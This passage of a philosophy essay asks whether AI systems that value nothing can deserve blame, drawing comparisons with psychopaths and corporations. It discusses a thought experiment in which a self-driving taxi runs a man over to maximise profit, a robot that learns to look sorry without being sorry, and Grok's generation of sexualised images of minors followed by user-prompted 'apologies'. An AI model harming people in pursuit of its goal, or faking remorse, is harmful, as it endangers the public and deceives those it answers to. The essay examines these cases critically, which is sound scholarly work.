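| Fischer and Ravizza | Not responsible, if he isn't receptive to moral reasons | Not responsible, unless a pattern of responses is enough |
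| Levy | Much less blameworthy, perhaps not at all | Not blameworthy |
| Watson, Shoemaker | His acts can reveal vices, but he isn't accountable | Its acts reveal no vices, and it isn't accountable |
| Nelkin | Neither cruel nor blameworthy | Neither cruel nor blameworthy |
| Scanlon, Talbert | Blameworthy | Not blameworthy, because it makes no judgement against anyone |

### What the psychopath has that the machine lacks

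Journalists have often compared AI systems to psychopaths. Nerantzi finds two similarities, the lack of moral emotions and the ability to choose effective means to an end. She has in mind the kind of psychopath who succeeds in finance, not the violent and impulsive kind. She argues that if we refuse to hold AI responsible because it lacks moral emotions, we should reconsider whether to punish psychopaths, who lack them too. People who are content to punish psychopaths need another reason to excuse AI. She accepts that differences between the two, such as in consciousness and the capacity to suffer, may still justify treating them differently.

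Nerantzi also describes both psychopaths and AI systems as rational calculators of their own interest. This fits psychopaths, who want things like money, excitement and admiration, and some of whom want other people to suffer. But a system that values nothing has no interest of its own. A route planner can find the fastest way to the airport without wanting to go there.

Nelkin imagines a psychopath who enjoys seeing people have a good time and likes to be the cause of it. She denies that he is kind, because he does nothing for their sake. Talbert thinks that something like gratitude is still appropriate, because the man is attracted to something that really is good. We don't usually feel less grateful to a stranger who says that helping us was a pleasure, even if we believe him. But a helpful chatbot that values nothing takes no pleasure in helping us and isn't attracted to anything, so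 Talbert's reason for gratitude doesn't apply to it.

If psychopaths are exempt from blame because they can't treat other people's interests as reasons, a machine that values nothing is exempt too, because it can't treat anything as a reason. But if psychopaths are blameworthy for their contempt, that doesn't tell us whether a machine without contempt is blameworthy. So someone can consistently blame psychopaths but not the machine.

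In 2010, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh compared emotionless robots with psychopaths, mainly out of concern about what such robots might do. He argued that if morality depends on emotions, robots that only follow rules will lack full moral agency and be dangerous. The comparison is misleading about the source of the danger. A psychopath typically breaks rules because he wants something they forbid. A robot that wants nothing has no such motive, but it can still do great harm if its rules are bad or don't cover the situation.

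The robots of the time lacked consciousness, mental states and feelings, and Coeckelbergh doubted that we could ever establish whether a robot had them. But he did not conclude that we should give up on moral robots. He thought future robots might learn to appear to have emotions and to be fully moral. He argued that relying on appearances was less of a problem than it might seem, because human morality relies on them too.

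We have to judge other people by how they appear, but we treat the appearance as evidence of what they feel. If the nurse's colleague looks stricken when he hears that the patient has found out, we take it as a sign that he is sorry, and we would change our minds if we learned that he had practised the look in a mirror. Psychopaths are notorious for this sort of deception, and Hare's checklist includes superficial charm and manipulation. A robot that had learned to look sorry without being sorry would resemble a psychopath more closely than one that only followed rules.

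## The robot taxi that runs a man over

A system that wants nothing has no motive to hurt anyone, but many machines have goals, at least in the engineer's sense, and can pursue them at other people's expense. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) argue in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* that such a machine can deserve blame for much the same reason a callous person does. They base their case on two imaginary taxi drivers.

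Travis is a human taxi driver who cares only about profit while driving. He has learned that he makes the most money by driving fast and obeying the traffic rules only when somebody might be watching. One night, in a long, narrow lane, he sees a man lying in the road. There is no room to drive round him, and stopping or turning back would take time. It is dark, the passengers are deep in conversation, and nobody will ever find out, so Travis runs the man over.

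Tesber is a self-driving taxi with the same goal and has learned the same things about traffic rules. It comes to a man lying in a similar lane. Its sensors detect the man, the empty street and the distracted passengers. Its software calculates that running him over is the most efficient way to maximise profit, and the taxi runs him over.

Travis is ruthless, and it seems fitting to think so and to disapprove of what he did. Altehenger and colleagues say the same about Tesber. They allow that its designers may be to blame as well.

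### From a missing desire to blame

The main premise comes from Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire*, a 2014 book in which the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder explain good will in terms of desire. To desire something intrinsically is to want it for its own sake and not as a means to something else. On their account, you care about something if you desire it intrinsically, and fail to care about it if you don't. The argument about Tesber then has five steps:

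1. An agent is blameworthy for an act if the agent's lack of an intrinsic desire for the right or the good explains the act.
2. Tesber can have intrinsic desires, and it has one for profit.
3. Tesber has no intrinsic desire for the right or the good.
4. This lack explains why Tesber ran the man over.
5. So Tesber is blameworthy for running the man over.

In the third step, what counts as desiring the right depends on which moral theory is true. If utilitarianism is true, it means wanting there to be as much happiness as possible. Someone can also desire a part of what is right, such as telling the truth, relieving suffering or not killing people. Tesber wants only profit while it is on the road, so it has none of these desires.

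The fourth step needs care, because a thing's absence doesn't always explain an outcome that its presence would have prevented. Arpaly and Schroeder compare two explanations of a failed harvest: that the rains did not arrive, and that aliens did not bring eternal life to every creature on Earth. Either event would have saved the crops, but only the first explanation is any good, because it could easily have rained, or as philosophers say, there are nearby possible worlds in which it rained. Altehenger and colleagues think Tesber's missing desire is like the missing rain. Its programmers could easily have given it a desire not to kill people, or it could have learned one, and then it would have stopped.

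On the same account, an agent can also be blameworthy for acting out of ill will, that is, on an intrinsic desire for something wrong or bad. Step 1 leaves this out. A combat drone whose only desire in battle was to kill people, whether or not they were legitimate targets, would show ill will. A healthcare robot that acted on an intrinsic desire to relieve suffering would show good will.

### Does Tesber want anything?

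Keshet, who denies that machines of this general kind are agents, would reject the argument's second step. Altehenger and colleagues defend that step by going through four theories of desire.

On the standard functionalist theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe will bring it about. Tesber is disposed to do whatever it calculates will bring in the most profit. A critic might say that these calculations aren't beliefs, because Tesber can't put them into words. Altehenger and colleagues reply that this requirement would also rule out desires in babies, most animals and people who have lost the use of language after brain damage.

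On a related theory, a desire is a state whose function is to cause behaviour of this sort. In animals, evolution or learning gives the state its function. Tesber has no evolutionary history, but its designers' intentions or its own learning could give one of its states that function.

Arpaly and Schroeder hold a third theory, the reward theory. Altehenger and colleagues explain it with the example of a dance. Ella moves her left foot forward, Louis moves his right foot back, and Ella smiles. Unless Louis fully expected the smile, seeing it makes his brain more likely to release a learning signal. The signal strengthens the connection between seeing her step and making his own, so he is more likely to step back at the right moment next time. On the reward theory, Louis's desire for people to smile at him is just the fact that his learning system responds to smiles in this way. Many AI systems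 learn by a similar mechanism. If Tesber's software strengthens whatever processes led to a profitable trip, then on this theory Tesber has an intrinsic desire for profit.

According to the fourth theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure at getting it or displeasure at not getting it. Tesber probably seems unlikely to have such feelings. But nobody knows which physical or functional properties feelings depend on, so Altehenger and colleagues say we can't rule them out in Tesber's case. Still, this uncertainty isn't a reason to think Tesber wants anything.

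These theories are rivals, so we can't add together the support each gives to the claim that Tesber has desires. Metapsychology's *Three Faces of Desire*, a review of the earlier book in which Schroeder proposed the reward theory, reports that he thought the standard theory and the pleasure-based theory were both flawed. Anyone who wants to use Arpaly and Schroeder's account of blame exactly as they meant it has to rely on the reward theory, which has an odd consequence for machines. Suppose engineers switch off Tesber's learning one afternoon and change nothing else. That night it drives exactly as before and runs a man over for the sake of the fare. But its software no longer responds to profit with a learning signal, so on the reward theory it no longer wants profit. Arpaly and Schroeder could say that the taxi is now running on something like habit. It is still strange that switching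 off learning should make a ruthless taxi blameless, especially since developers often do this before they release a system.

### Ruthless but not resented

Altehenger and colleagues claim only that Tesber is blameworthy in the sense of attributability. They mean that its act reveals something bad about it, so it is fitting to call it ruthless and to disapprove. They don't claim that anyone should resent Tesber, that it deserves punishment or that it owes anybody a justification. Their claim also doesn't depend on whether blaming machines does any good, which Altehenger and Menges (2024) discuss in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*.

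Altehenger and colleagues rely heavily on this restriction when they reply to objections. One objection is that small children, dogs and rattlesnakes also have desires but no desire for the right, so the account seems to make them blameworthy too. They answer that biology prevents a dog or a toddler from having a sophisticated desire such as the desire not to kill people. No nearby possible world contains a dog with that desire, so its absence doesn't explain what the dog does. They add that even if the account did make dogs blameworthy, this would be tolerable, because nobody is proposing to punish a dog.

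Another objection is that the conclusion is too hard to believe. They reply that it is easier to believe once we remember how little it implies. They add that if it is absurd, then either a serious theory of blame or some very influential theories of desire must be false, which would be worth knowing. This is fair, and some readers will take the argument as a reason to reject the theory of blame or the theories of desire.

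Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä object that a robot is like a manipulated person. Engineers gave the robot its goals, and it can't shed them, so it isn't responsible for acting on them. Altehenger and colleagues reply that a bad history may make it unfair to punish someone without making him any less bad. If evil neuroscientists had made Travis ruthless, he would still be ruthless. Besides, people are also born with desires they didn't choose. This is a good answer to Hakli and Mäkelä, but it assumes that Tesber has a character to begin with, and that what the engineers put into it counts as ruthlessness.

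Smith would also challenge the restriction to attributability, because she thinks there is only one kind of moral responsibility. She would say that Tesber is either responsible in every sense or not responsible at all. Altehenger and colleagues agree that combining her view with theirs would have implausible results, and they assume she is wrong.

### An algorithm that cares less about some people

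Babic and Johnson King (2023) go further in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, arguing that a decision is unfair, whatever its outcomes, when the decision-maker is less concerned about some groups than others. This concern shows in how bad the decision-maker considers different errors to be. According to Altehenger and colleagues, Babic and Johnson King think that algorithms can show too little concern in this way, and that resentment and indignation can then be appropriate.

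Suppose that a program recommends whether to hold arrested people in jail until their trials. It can make two kinds of error, jailing someone who would have stayed out of trouble or releasing someone who commits a crime. If the program treats a needless jailing as *w* times as bad as a mistaken release, it will keep its expected losses lowest by jailing people whose probability of committing a crime is above

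*t* = *w* / (*w* + 1)

If *w* is 3, the threshold *t* is 75%. At that level, jailing someone carries a 25% chance of an error with weight 3, and releasing him carries a 75% chance of an error with weight 1, so the expected losses are equal. If *w* is 1, the threshold is 50%.

Now suppose the program uses a *w* of 3 for people from the north of the city and a *w* of 1 for people from the south. Ann is from the north, Bob is from the south, and each has a 60% chance of committing a crime. The program releases Ann and jails Bob. It estimates the same danger from both, but it gives Bob's freedom a third of the weight it gives Ann's.

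People outside the court usually can't see these weights. They can count errors, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains that Babic and Johnson King treat a difference between groups in the ratio of the two errors as prima facie evidence of unfairness. It is no more than that, because groups can differ in this ratio even when the program gives everyone the same weight. Say the threshold is 50% for everybody, and the police arrest 100 people from each side of the city:

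| | People at 20% risk | People at 60% risk | Jailed needlessly | Released by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80 | 20 | 8 | 16 |
| South | 20 | 80 | 32 | 4 |

In the north there is one needless jailing for every two mistaken releases, and in the south there are eight needless jailings for every mistaken release, even though everyone's freedom counts equally. A real dispute of this sort concerns COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white ones. Its defenders replied that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. When the groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect program can satisfy both standards. So we can't tell from ProPublica's figures whether the program, or anyone who built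 it, cared less about black defendants.

If Bob does learn the weights, he has good reason to be indignant, but not necessarily with the program. Suppose a hotel manager makes the smoke alarms less sensitive in the staff quarters than in the guests' rooms, to avoid false alarms. The settings show that someone cares less about the staff, and the staff should resent the manager rather than the alarms.

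It is harder to say whom Bob should resent if nobody chose the weights. The program might have learned them from thousands of past decisions by judges who each leaned slightly against people from the south and never noticed. Babic and Johnson King don't think algorithms make moral judgements in the ordinary sense, but Altehenger and colleagues report them as saying that an algorithm can tend to regard some things as having evaluative significance. They also deny that Arpaly and Schroeder's theory applies to the algorithms they have in mind. But if a programmer had typed in the same weights, we would readily see them as a record of somebody else's priorities. Learning them from judges doesn't obviously make them the program's own concern.

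### A stone has no concern for anyone either

A boulder that rolls into the lane and kills the man has no concern for him, but nobody would criticise it for that. Travis also lacks concern for the man, but in him this is indifference, which is a fault. To tell whether Tesber is more like Travis or the boulder, we need to know what turns a lack of concern into indifference.

Altehenger and colleagues can easily exclude the boulder. For Arpaly and Schroeder, a missing desire has to explain an act by showing how the act made sense given what the agent did want, and the boulder didn't want anything. A lack of concern would then be a fault in anything that has desires and could easily have had better ones.

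This condition is too easy to meet. If a lift were trained by reward to carry as many passengers an hour as possible, it might learn to shut its doors quickly, and one morning the doors might knock down an old man with a walking frame. On the reward theory, this lift wants to move passengers but has no desire to avoid injuring them. Its engineers could easily have added that desire, and then it would have waited. Every step of the argument about Tesber applies to the lift, but the lift is badly designed rather than ruthless.

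The appeal to nearby possible worlds is also a problem. Suppose one taxi company has software that would give its cars a desire not to kill, but leaves it out to save money. Another company uses an old design that cannot support such a desire. A car from each company runs a man over for an equal fare. By the test, only the first car is blameworthy, because only it could easily have had the desire. But that is a difference between the companies, and if it makes anyone more blameworthy, it is the managers who left the software out. The test might also excuse a psychopath whose brain could never have developed concern for others, although Altehenger and colleagues want to allow that psychopaths can be blameworthy in their sense.

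Perhaps a lack of concern is a fault only in something that can care. Véliz (2021) defends a view like this in *Moral zombies*. A moral zombie would act just as a person does but feel nothing. She argues that it could not be a moral agent, because nobody can understand what it is to inflict pain without knowing what pain is like. You needn't have had the same pain, since people who have never given birth can feel for a woman in labour. But a robot that offers to carry your shopping has never felt any pain, so your struggle triggers an instruction without giving it a reason to help. Véliz writes that "entities that do not feel cannot value", and what cannot value cannot act for moral reasons. At most, much like the program that jailed Bob, it has a list of items with a numerical weight for each.

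Some of Véliz's supporting arguments are weaker. She says you can't persuade an algorithm with reasons, only reprogram it. But people now talk chatbots out of plans every day by pointing out a drawback. Véliz could answer that a drawback isn't really a reason for a thing that feels nothing, but then her point about persuasion adds nothing to her point about feeling. She also warns that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who made them will escape blame. That might be a good reason not to blame a machine, but it is the wrong kind of reason for thinking the machine isn't blameworthy. She also overlooks the possibility of blaming both the machine and its makers. Altehenger and colleagues reject her claim that ill will requires feeling, without arguing against it at length.

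The boulder and the lift are not at fault, since they can't care about anything. But being able to care isn't enough to make something blameworthy. A dog that trots past the injured man to get at a dropped sandwich can care, and may pine for days when its owner is away. It still isn't callous towards the man, because it doesn't see that a stranger's injury gives it any reason to act.

This suggests a third condition, the ability to recognise moral reasons, which Arpaly made central in her earlier work. According to a review of her book *Merit, Meaning, and Human Bondage* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks a person who responds to good moral reasons shows good will, even without realising that they are moral reasons, and someone who fails to respond to them shows indifference or ill will. In a passage that Véliz quotes, Arpaly says we can't blame a creature that can't be expected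 to notice what is morally relevant, just as we don't expect an elephant to notice legal considerations.

As far as the story tells us, Tesber notices the man only as something in its way. It has learned that breaking traffic rules is bad for business when people are watching, but that is not a moral reason. Its makers could add a language model that explains, when asked, why a man's life matters more than a fare. Like the hospital's letter-writing system, the improved Tesber would meet the condition if explaining a reason is enough for recognising it. If it must also be able to treat that reason as a reason, the condition again requires the ability to care.

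| | Has desires | Is able to care | Can recognise moral reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boulder | No | No | No |
| A dog | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tesber | Yes, on most theories | Not if caring requires feeling | No |
| Tesber with a language model | Yes, on most theories | Not if caring requires feeling | Yes, if explaining them is enough |
| Travis | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Travis would be distraught if somebody ran over his brother, and he knows that the man in the road may be somebody's brother. He can care about people and see why he should, yet he gives this man's life no weight. The dog can't see why it should care, and the improved taxi may be unable to care. A lack of concern is indifference only in someone who has both abilities. A functionalist could accept this and still deny that caring requires feeling. On that view, a future taxi might become indifferent without feeling anything, but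 it would need much more than a single goal and a learning signal.

### Does Tesber value profit?

Tesber pursues its goal with some ingenuity. Whether it values nothing depends on whether its desire for profit, in the reward theory's sense of "desire", counts as valuing profit.

Arpaly and Schroeder come close to saying that it does. According to a review of their book *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they hold that to act for a reason is to act on an intrinsic desire. If so, profit is a reason for Tesber, and Tesber has at least the beginnings of a value, so it isn't an example of something that values nothing yet deserves blame. A system that valued nothing would have no intrinsic desires. None of its acts would make sense in light of what it wanted, and it would be as blameless as the boulder. But on this view, even very simple systems have values. The lift would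 value speed, and a few lines of code that learn to win at noughts and crosses would value winning.

Watson's squash player is a reason to resist this, since he wants to hit his opponent but doesn't value doing so. On Scheffler's account, valuing also requires emotions that the valuer experiences as merited. Travis is annoyed when he loses a fare and thinks he has every right to be, whereas Tesber's software adjusts some numbers.

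Arpaly and Schroeder would object that they don't think of desires as mere impulses. In people, intrinsic desires commonly produce many feelings and guide attention and learning. But the two philosophers say that desires have these effects only contingently, which leaves room for a desire that produces none of the feelings, as Tesber's desire for profit may. Anyone who finds it plausible that a person with no desire for what is right lacks good will is probably thinking of a desire with all its usual effects. Tesber's learning signal shows at most that it has a desire in the sense that doesn't require feelings.

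If wanting profit in this thin sense isn't valuing it, Tesber cares about neither profit nor the man, so it can't put money before a life as Travis does. Tesber is dangerous and should be taken off the road, but it isn't ruthless or selfish.

On the theory that desires are dispositions to feel pleasure and displeasure, wanting profit would be much closer to valuing it. A taxi that was miserable whenever it lost a fare would be less like a boulder. But this theory also gives us the least reason to think that Tesber wants anything.

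## The company that is blamed though it feels nothing

Customers resented Intel for selling faulty chips. Its chief executive may have felt sorry, but the company could not, because a company has no feelings of its own. If the customers were right to resent Intel, it seems that something without feelings can deserve resentment, and then perhaps a machine can too.

### A ferry with its doors open

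On 6 March 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its doors open, flooded and capsized. The Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* puts the death toll at 193. Justice Barry Sheen, who led the official inquiry, said the captain, the first officer and an assistant bosun shared responsibility. But he also found that a "disease of sloppiness" had affected the management of the ferry's owner, Townsend Thoresen, from top to bottom, according to the Los Angeles Times' *North Sea Disaster Probe Cites Ferry Line's 'Sloppiness'*. The newspaper's *Judge Blames 'Sloppiness' in Ferry Wreck* reports that he accused the owners of "staggering complacency".

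List (2021) takes this example from the philosopher Philip Pettit in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. List writes that, despite long legal proceedings, the law held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed appropriate. He thinks that holding the company itself responsible for its terrible safety procedures might have filled this gap in responsibility.

The ferry doesn't prove his point, because many managers may each have been a little sloppy, and their shares of the blame may add up to the whole. A better test would be a company that does something wrong even though nobody in it was in favour of doing it.

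Suppose three directors of a ferry line are discussing whether to stop checking the doors before each sailing. They agree to stop only if the checks delay the ships, the crew would notice an open door anyway, and the regulations allow it.

| | Does the check cause delays? | Would the crew notice anyway? | Do the regulations allow it? | Drop the check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irene | Yes | Yes | No | No |
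| Victor | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Paula | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company settles each of the three questions by majority and draws the conclusion from those answers, it will drop the check, even though every director would keep it. The directors would probably notice this in a single meeting, but they could miss it if they settled the questions in different years and each answer became company policy. Pettit argues that organisations are under strong pressure to decide this way because they have to stay consistent with their earlier decisions.

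If a ship then sinks, all the directors can truthfully say they wanted to keep the check. They may still deserve blame for following a procedure when lives were at stake. But none of them shared the company's judgement that the check was unnecessary.

List gives three conditions for holding a group responsible, which he adapts from *Group Agency*, his 2011 book with Pettit:

- the group can judge its options right or wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgements;
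- it has the information it needs to make them, or reasonable access to it;
- it has control over which option it takes.

A ferry company whose safety committee can inspect the ships and stop a sailing plausibly meets all three conditions. None of the conditions is about feelings, and List denies that responsibility requires consciousness.

### Why emotion might be necessary

Smith and Vickers (2021), in *Statistically responsible artificial intelligences*, hold that nothing without emotions can be morally responsible. They start from Strawson's account of resentment and ask what abilities are missing in people who are exempt from it. Following the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi, they base the standard on the abilities that members of our actual moral community ordinarily have. These include the ability to hold attitudes such as resentment, to recognise them in others as demands for a certain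 kind of regard, and to respond to those demands.

They require emotion because they think it is part of these attitudes. A program that felt nothing might detect an insult and compose a stiff reply, but it wouldn't resent the insult. It would therefore lack one of the abilities that make someone a full member of the moral community.

Smith and Vickers use "weak AI" for a system that may behave just like a person but has no inner life or will. A strong AI would behave the same way and have an inner life. They conclude that weak AI is never morally responsible. Resenting a weak AI would be like blaming the coffee table you banged your knee on. Strong AI, they conclude, could be morally responsible if it had the right emotional capacities.

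The conclusion about weak AI nearly follows from its definition, since something without a will can't show ill will. Finding out which systems are weak is harder. Smith and Vickers recommend a rule from octopus research, that we should ascribe human-like capacities only when nothing else explains the behaviour. This rule works better for octopuses than for chatbots, because a chatbot's angry words could always be imitation.

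Smith and Vickers also consider what would happen if weak AI became so common that having no emotions was ordinary. They reply that we wouldn't start blaming three-year-olds for murder if 55% of the world's population were three or younger. That is surely right, but it suggests that an ability's importance doesn't depend on how common it is. We exempt small children from blame because of what they can't do, however many of them there are. So Smith and Vickers still have to explain why responsibility requires emotion.

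Smith and Vickers discuss, with apparent approval, Deborah Tollefsen's argument that people blame tobacco companies, and not just their chief executives, for lying about cigarettes. Tollefsen thinks such blame can be appropriate because a company can deliberate as a group and take moral criticism into account. But a tobacco company itself has no more inner life than a weak AI. If whatever we blame must itself have the relevant emotions, then resenting a tobacco company is as confused as resenting a coffee table.

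### Guilt without the feeling

*Corporate Crocodile Tears* (Björnsson and Hess, 2017) argues that a company can be responsible without feelings if something in it functions as guilt and indignation do in people. Guilt keeps your attention on what you did. It also disposes you to accept criticism, compensate the victim and change your ways, even if you gain nothing by it.

They imagine a chemical manufacturer called Acme. A competitor accuses it of polluting a river, and after a quick investigation Acme's board votes to accept responsibility. Acme reprimands the managers who designed the production line, hires a consultant, donates to environmental causes and prepares to clean up the river. Perhaps none of its employees feels guilty or even believes the accusation. They act on Acme's position anyway, just as they would carry out a sales plan they thought foolish. Then the consultant discovers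 that the competitor caused the pollution and probably blamed Acme to hide it. Acme withdraws its apologies, publishes the evidence and considers how to retaliate, much as an indignant person would.

Björnsson and Hess argue that Acme may compensate victims simply because its policy is to do so whenever it is responsible, though a cynic will say it only wants to protect its image. Acme may have adopted the policy partly to protect its image, but human guilt may also have evolved because it was useful, and this doesn't make a guilty person insincere.

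They deny that guilt has to hurt. They suggest that victims want wrongdoers to feel pain because pain is disruptive and unwelcome. A company that tries to change its values also suffers an unwelcome disruption, because its old habits conflict with the new values. This is the least convincing part of their argument, since a new payroll system can disrupt a company just as badly. The families of people who drowned want somebody to grasp what was lost, and disruption alone doesn't give them that.

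Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, thinks that angry blame demands remorse. He cites psychological research in which sincere remorse is by far the best predictor of forgiveness. To feel remorse, on his account, is to see what you did from the victim's point of view and be pained by it. Companies can't do this, so he concludes that they are answerable but not accountable. We can disapprove of their decisions and protest against them, but angry blame is out of place. His example is the 2010 explosion on BP's *Deepwater Horizon* rig, which killed eleven workers and caused an enormous oil spill. People looking for a target boycotted BP petrol stations, but BP had sold them years before, so the boycott hurt independent owners.

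Björnsson challenges Shoemaker with a case in which BP brings in independent experts, shows that it understands the outrage, repairs what it can and meets regularly to discuss what it should have done differently. It is hard to see what more anyone could ask for. Shoemaker replies that if he began to doubt BP's sincerity, there would be nothing left to find out, because no feeling lies behind its decisions.

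But he concedes that perhaps we really want sincerity, and remorse is only the human way of showing it. A company might show it by committing in advance to an automatic response to its own wrongdoing, one expensive enough to convince us. He thinks companies would have to do much more than they do now.

Engineers could easily make a machine shut down automatically for a month whenever it injured someone. But such a response shows sincerity only if the wrongdoer loses something by it. A company that gives up a year's profit loses something it was pursuing and its owners wanted, while a system that values nothing loses nothing it cares about when it shuts down.

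### Borrowed concern

Acme may also seem guilty because it contains people who know what guilt is. Björnsson and Hess suggest that it could hire people with a good practical understanding of guilt and give them more authority. They also agree with the philosopher Paul Russell that a company's guilt will normally go deeper if its employees share it. One could reply that companies have no concern of their own, only the concern their members feel. Tollefsen had similarly proposed that employees can feel emotions on behalf of their company, but she admitted that this isn't quite the same as the company having them.

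Björnsson and Hess would say that the guilt is still Acme's. They compare a company's members to the processes inside a person's head, which influence what she does without making her less responsible for it. This is a good defence of the claim that Acme acts for itself. But employees, unlike neurons, can feel guilty, so the comparison doesn't rule out that Acme's guilt is borrowed from theirs.

A ferry line staffed entirely by calm psychopaths would show how much a company may depend on its employees' ability to care. They would follow the safety manual, which covers open doors, because the company pays them to. But the manual doesn't mention wheelchairs, and a passenger writes to say she couldn't get hers near the lifeboats. An ordinary clerk might worry about the letter all evening and see the manager in the morning, but this clerk files it despite understanding the danger. The company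 could add a rule about wheelchairs, but someone would first have to care enough to propose it.

Borrowing also makes sense of people's resentment of Townsend Thoresen. Its managers could have cared about the passengers, but they ran the company with too little regard for their safety. We can resent that without finding a single culprit or supposing that the company has feelings. The three directors who all wanted to keep the check showed less disregard for people than those managers did, so Shoemaker's disapproval may be the most that their company deserves.

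### List's machine with insurance

List applies the theory of group agency to AI. In his minimal sense, an agent must have:

- states that represent how things are;
- states that represent how it would like things to be;
- the ability to act on both, in pursuit of its goals.

A ferry line qualifies as a minimal agent, and so can a self-driving car. List suggests that a company is a kind of AI that runs on people instead of electronics. But some minimal agents, such as animals, aren't responsible for what they do. To be responsible, an AI system would also have to meet the conditions about moral judgement, information and control. List thought that the systems of 2021 didn't meet them, but he saw no reason in principle why a machine couldn't.

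He worries about responsibility gaps, harms for which neither the machine nor any human seems to be responsible. He does not argue that a machine must be responsible because somebody has to be. A hurricane can do terrible damage that is no one's fault, but this doesn't make the hurricane responsible.

He proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take full responsibility. Assets, financial guarantees or insurance might be needed to cover fines and compensation. If nobody can make the system responsible but society still wants to use it, he suggests strict liability, under which the owners or operators pay even if they did nothing wrong. A published comment, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects that requiring moral AI is too demanding when a system's quality can be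 checked in other ways. It also argues that transferring responsibility to a group can fill a gap only if there are independent grounds for holding that group responsible.

Insurance can settle who pays, but it can't make resentment fitting. Shoemaker reports that the oil spill cost BP over $42 billion in criminal and civil payments, and he treats these as separate from whether anyone can properly be angry with BP. If Tesber had insurance, the dead man's family would receive some money, just as they would if a badly fixed roof tile had killed him and the building had insurance.

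The comparison with companies shows that an agent need not be a single human being, and that we can make something liable for harm without settling whether it feels anything, but it is less helpful about moral judgement. One of List's referees pointed out that a company may respond to moral reasons only because its members do, and that an AI system has no members. List replied that only the ability to respond matters, and that a machine might achieve it by some other means. A machine may be able to give the right answers that way. But as List himself notes, human beings make up a company, whereas they typically only design an AI system and put it into operation. The people in a ferry company can mind when it neglects its passengers, but a system that values nothing has nobody inside it who can mind what it does.

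A language model learns from the writing of millions of people who cared about things, but unlike a company's employees, those people are not there to read complaints.

Björnsson and Hess could say that a machine can be responsible without anyone inside it. For them, the part of caring that matters for responsibility is recognising what is morally relevant, responding to it for reasons that aren't merely strategic, and examining yourself when you have failed to. A machine organised like Acme might do all of this, but on their view it would then care about something. Whether companies care in this way or borrow their members' concern, our practice of blaming them doesn't support blaming a system that neither cares nor has members whose concern it can borrow.

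Companies can also hand more of their work to machines. At the University of Oxford's 2025 workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, David Storrs-Fox gave a talk on whether a mixed group of humans and AI systems can be blameworthy. If a company's concern comes from the people in it, the answer depends on what the humans in the group can still notice and change. A hospital might let a program answer complaints, then review accidents, then write the safety rules. As long as doctors and managers read the results and can object, patients can resent the hospital for ignoring them. If all of those staff left and the programs kept sending letters in the hospital's name, the hospital would have nobody whose indifference patients could resent.

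## Grok's two apologies

Grok, a chatbot developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users in public on X, the social network Musk owns. On 28 December 2025 it generated and posted a sexualised image of two young girls because a user asked for one, and it made many similar images of women and children that winter. Four days after that post, an apology that no person had written appeared on Grok's account, addressed to the "Dear Community" and expressing deep regret for the image. A second message, signed "Unapologetically, Grok", soon followed. It called the image "just pixels" and told people who couldn't handle innovation to log off.

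Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* gives the requests behind both messages. A user told Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened", and somebody in the replies asked for "a defiant non-apology". The London Economic's *Grok says 'Meesa so sorry' for sharing indecent images of young girls* (2026) reproduces a third version, which a user requested in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a clownish *Star Wars* character.

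### Who was apologising?

Many news outlets reported the first message and left out the request. CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors* even said that Grok had "independently taken some responsibility". The Hill's *Musk's AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls* (2026), though, mentioned below its headline that a user had asked for the apology. Gizmodo pointed out that the apology didn't come from xAI. Reporters who wrote to xAI got an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies".

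The journalist Parker Molloy (2026), in *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, rightly criticized these reports for letting xAI avoid responsibility. A headline beginning "Grok says" suggests that somebody at the company has found the problem and is dealing with it. Grok had posted that "we" were urgently fixing lapses in safeguards, but the company had not told reporters this.

The reason in Molloy's title is weaker, because companies aren't sentient either and they apologise. In July 2025, after Grok had praised Hitler, xAI's staff used the Grok account to apologise for its "horrific behavior" and blamed a faulty update, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Ha (2025), in *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist & antisemitic posts*, judged this to be an official statement rather than the chatbot's own output. A reader who saw only the account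 name could hardly have told the July apology from the January one, but only the July apology came from people who could commit xAI to something.

### What an apology needs

Someone who apologises properly acknowledges that what happened was wrong, owns it as their doing, regrets it, and commits themselves to acting differently.

| | The "heartfelt apology" | The "defiant non-apology" |
|---|---|---|
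| Acknowledging the wrong | The image violated ethical standards and perhaps the law | "It's just pixels" |
| Owning it | "I generated and shared" it, but safeguards failed | "I generated" it, "big deal" |
| Regret | Deep regret, and sorrow for "any harm caused" | None |
| Commitment to change | xAI is reviewing the matter | "Deal with it" |

The first message is a better acknowledgement than many that people write. It gives the date, the girls' estimated ages and the possible crime. But it is not addressed to the girls, and the phrase "any harm" leaves open whether there was harm.

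Both messages contain the words "I generated", so taking responsibility for a wrong must require more than admitting to it. The person must also accept that others may hold them accountable for it. The first message moves straight on to a failure in safeguards, which were xAI's responsibility.

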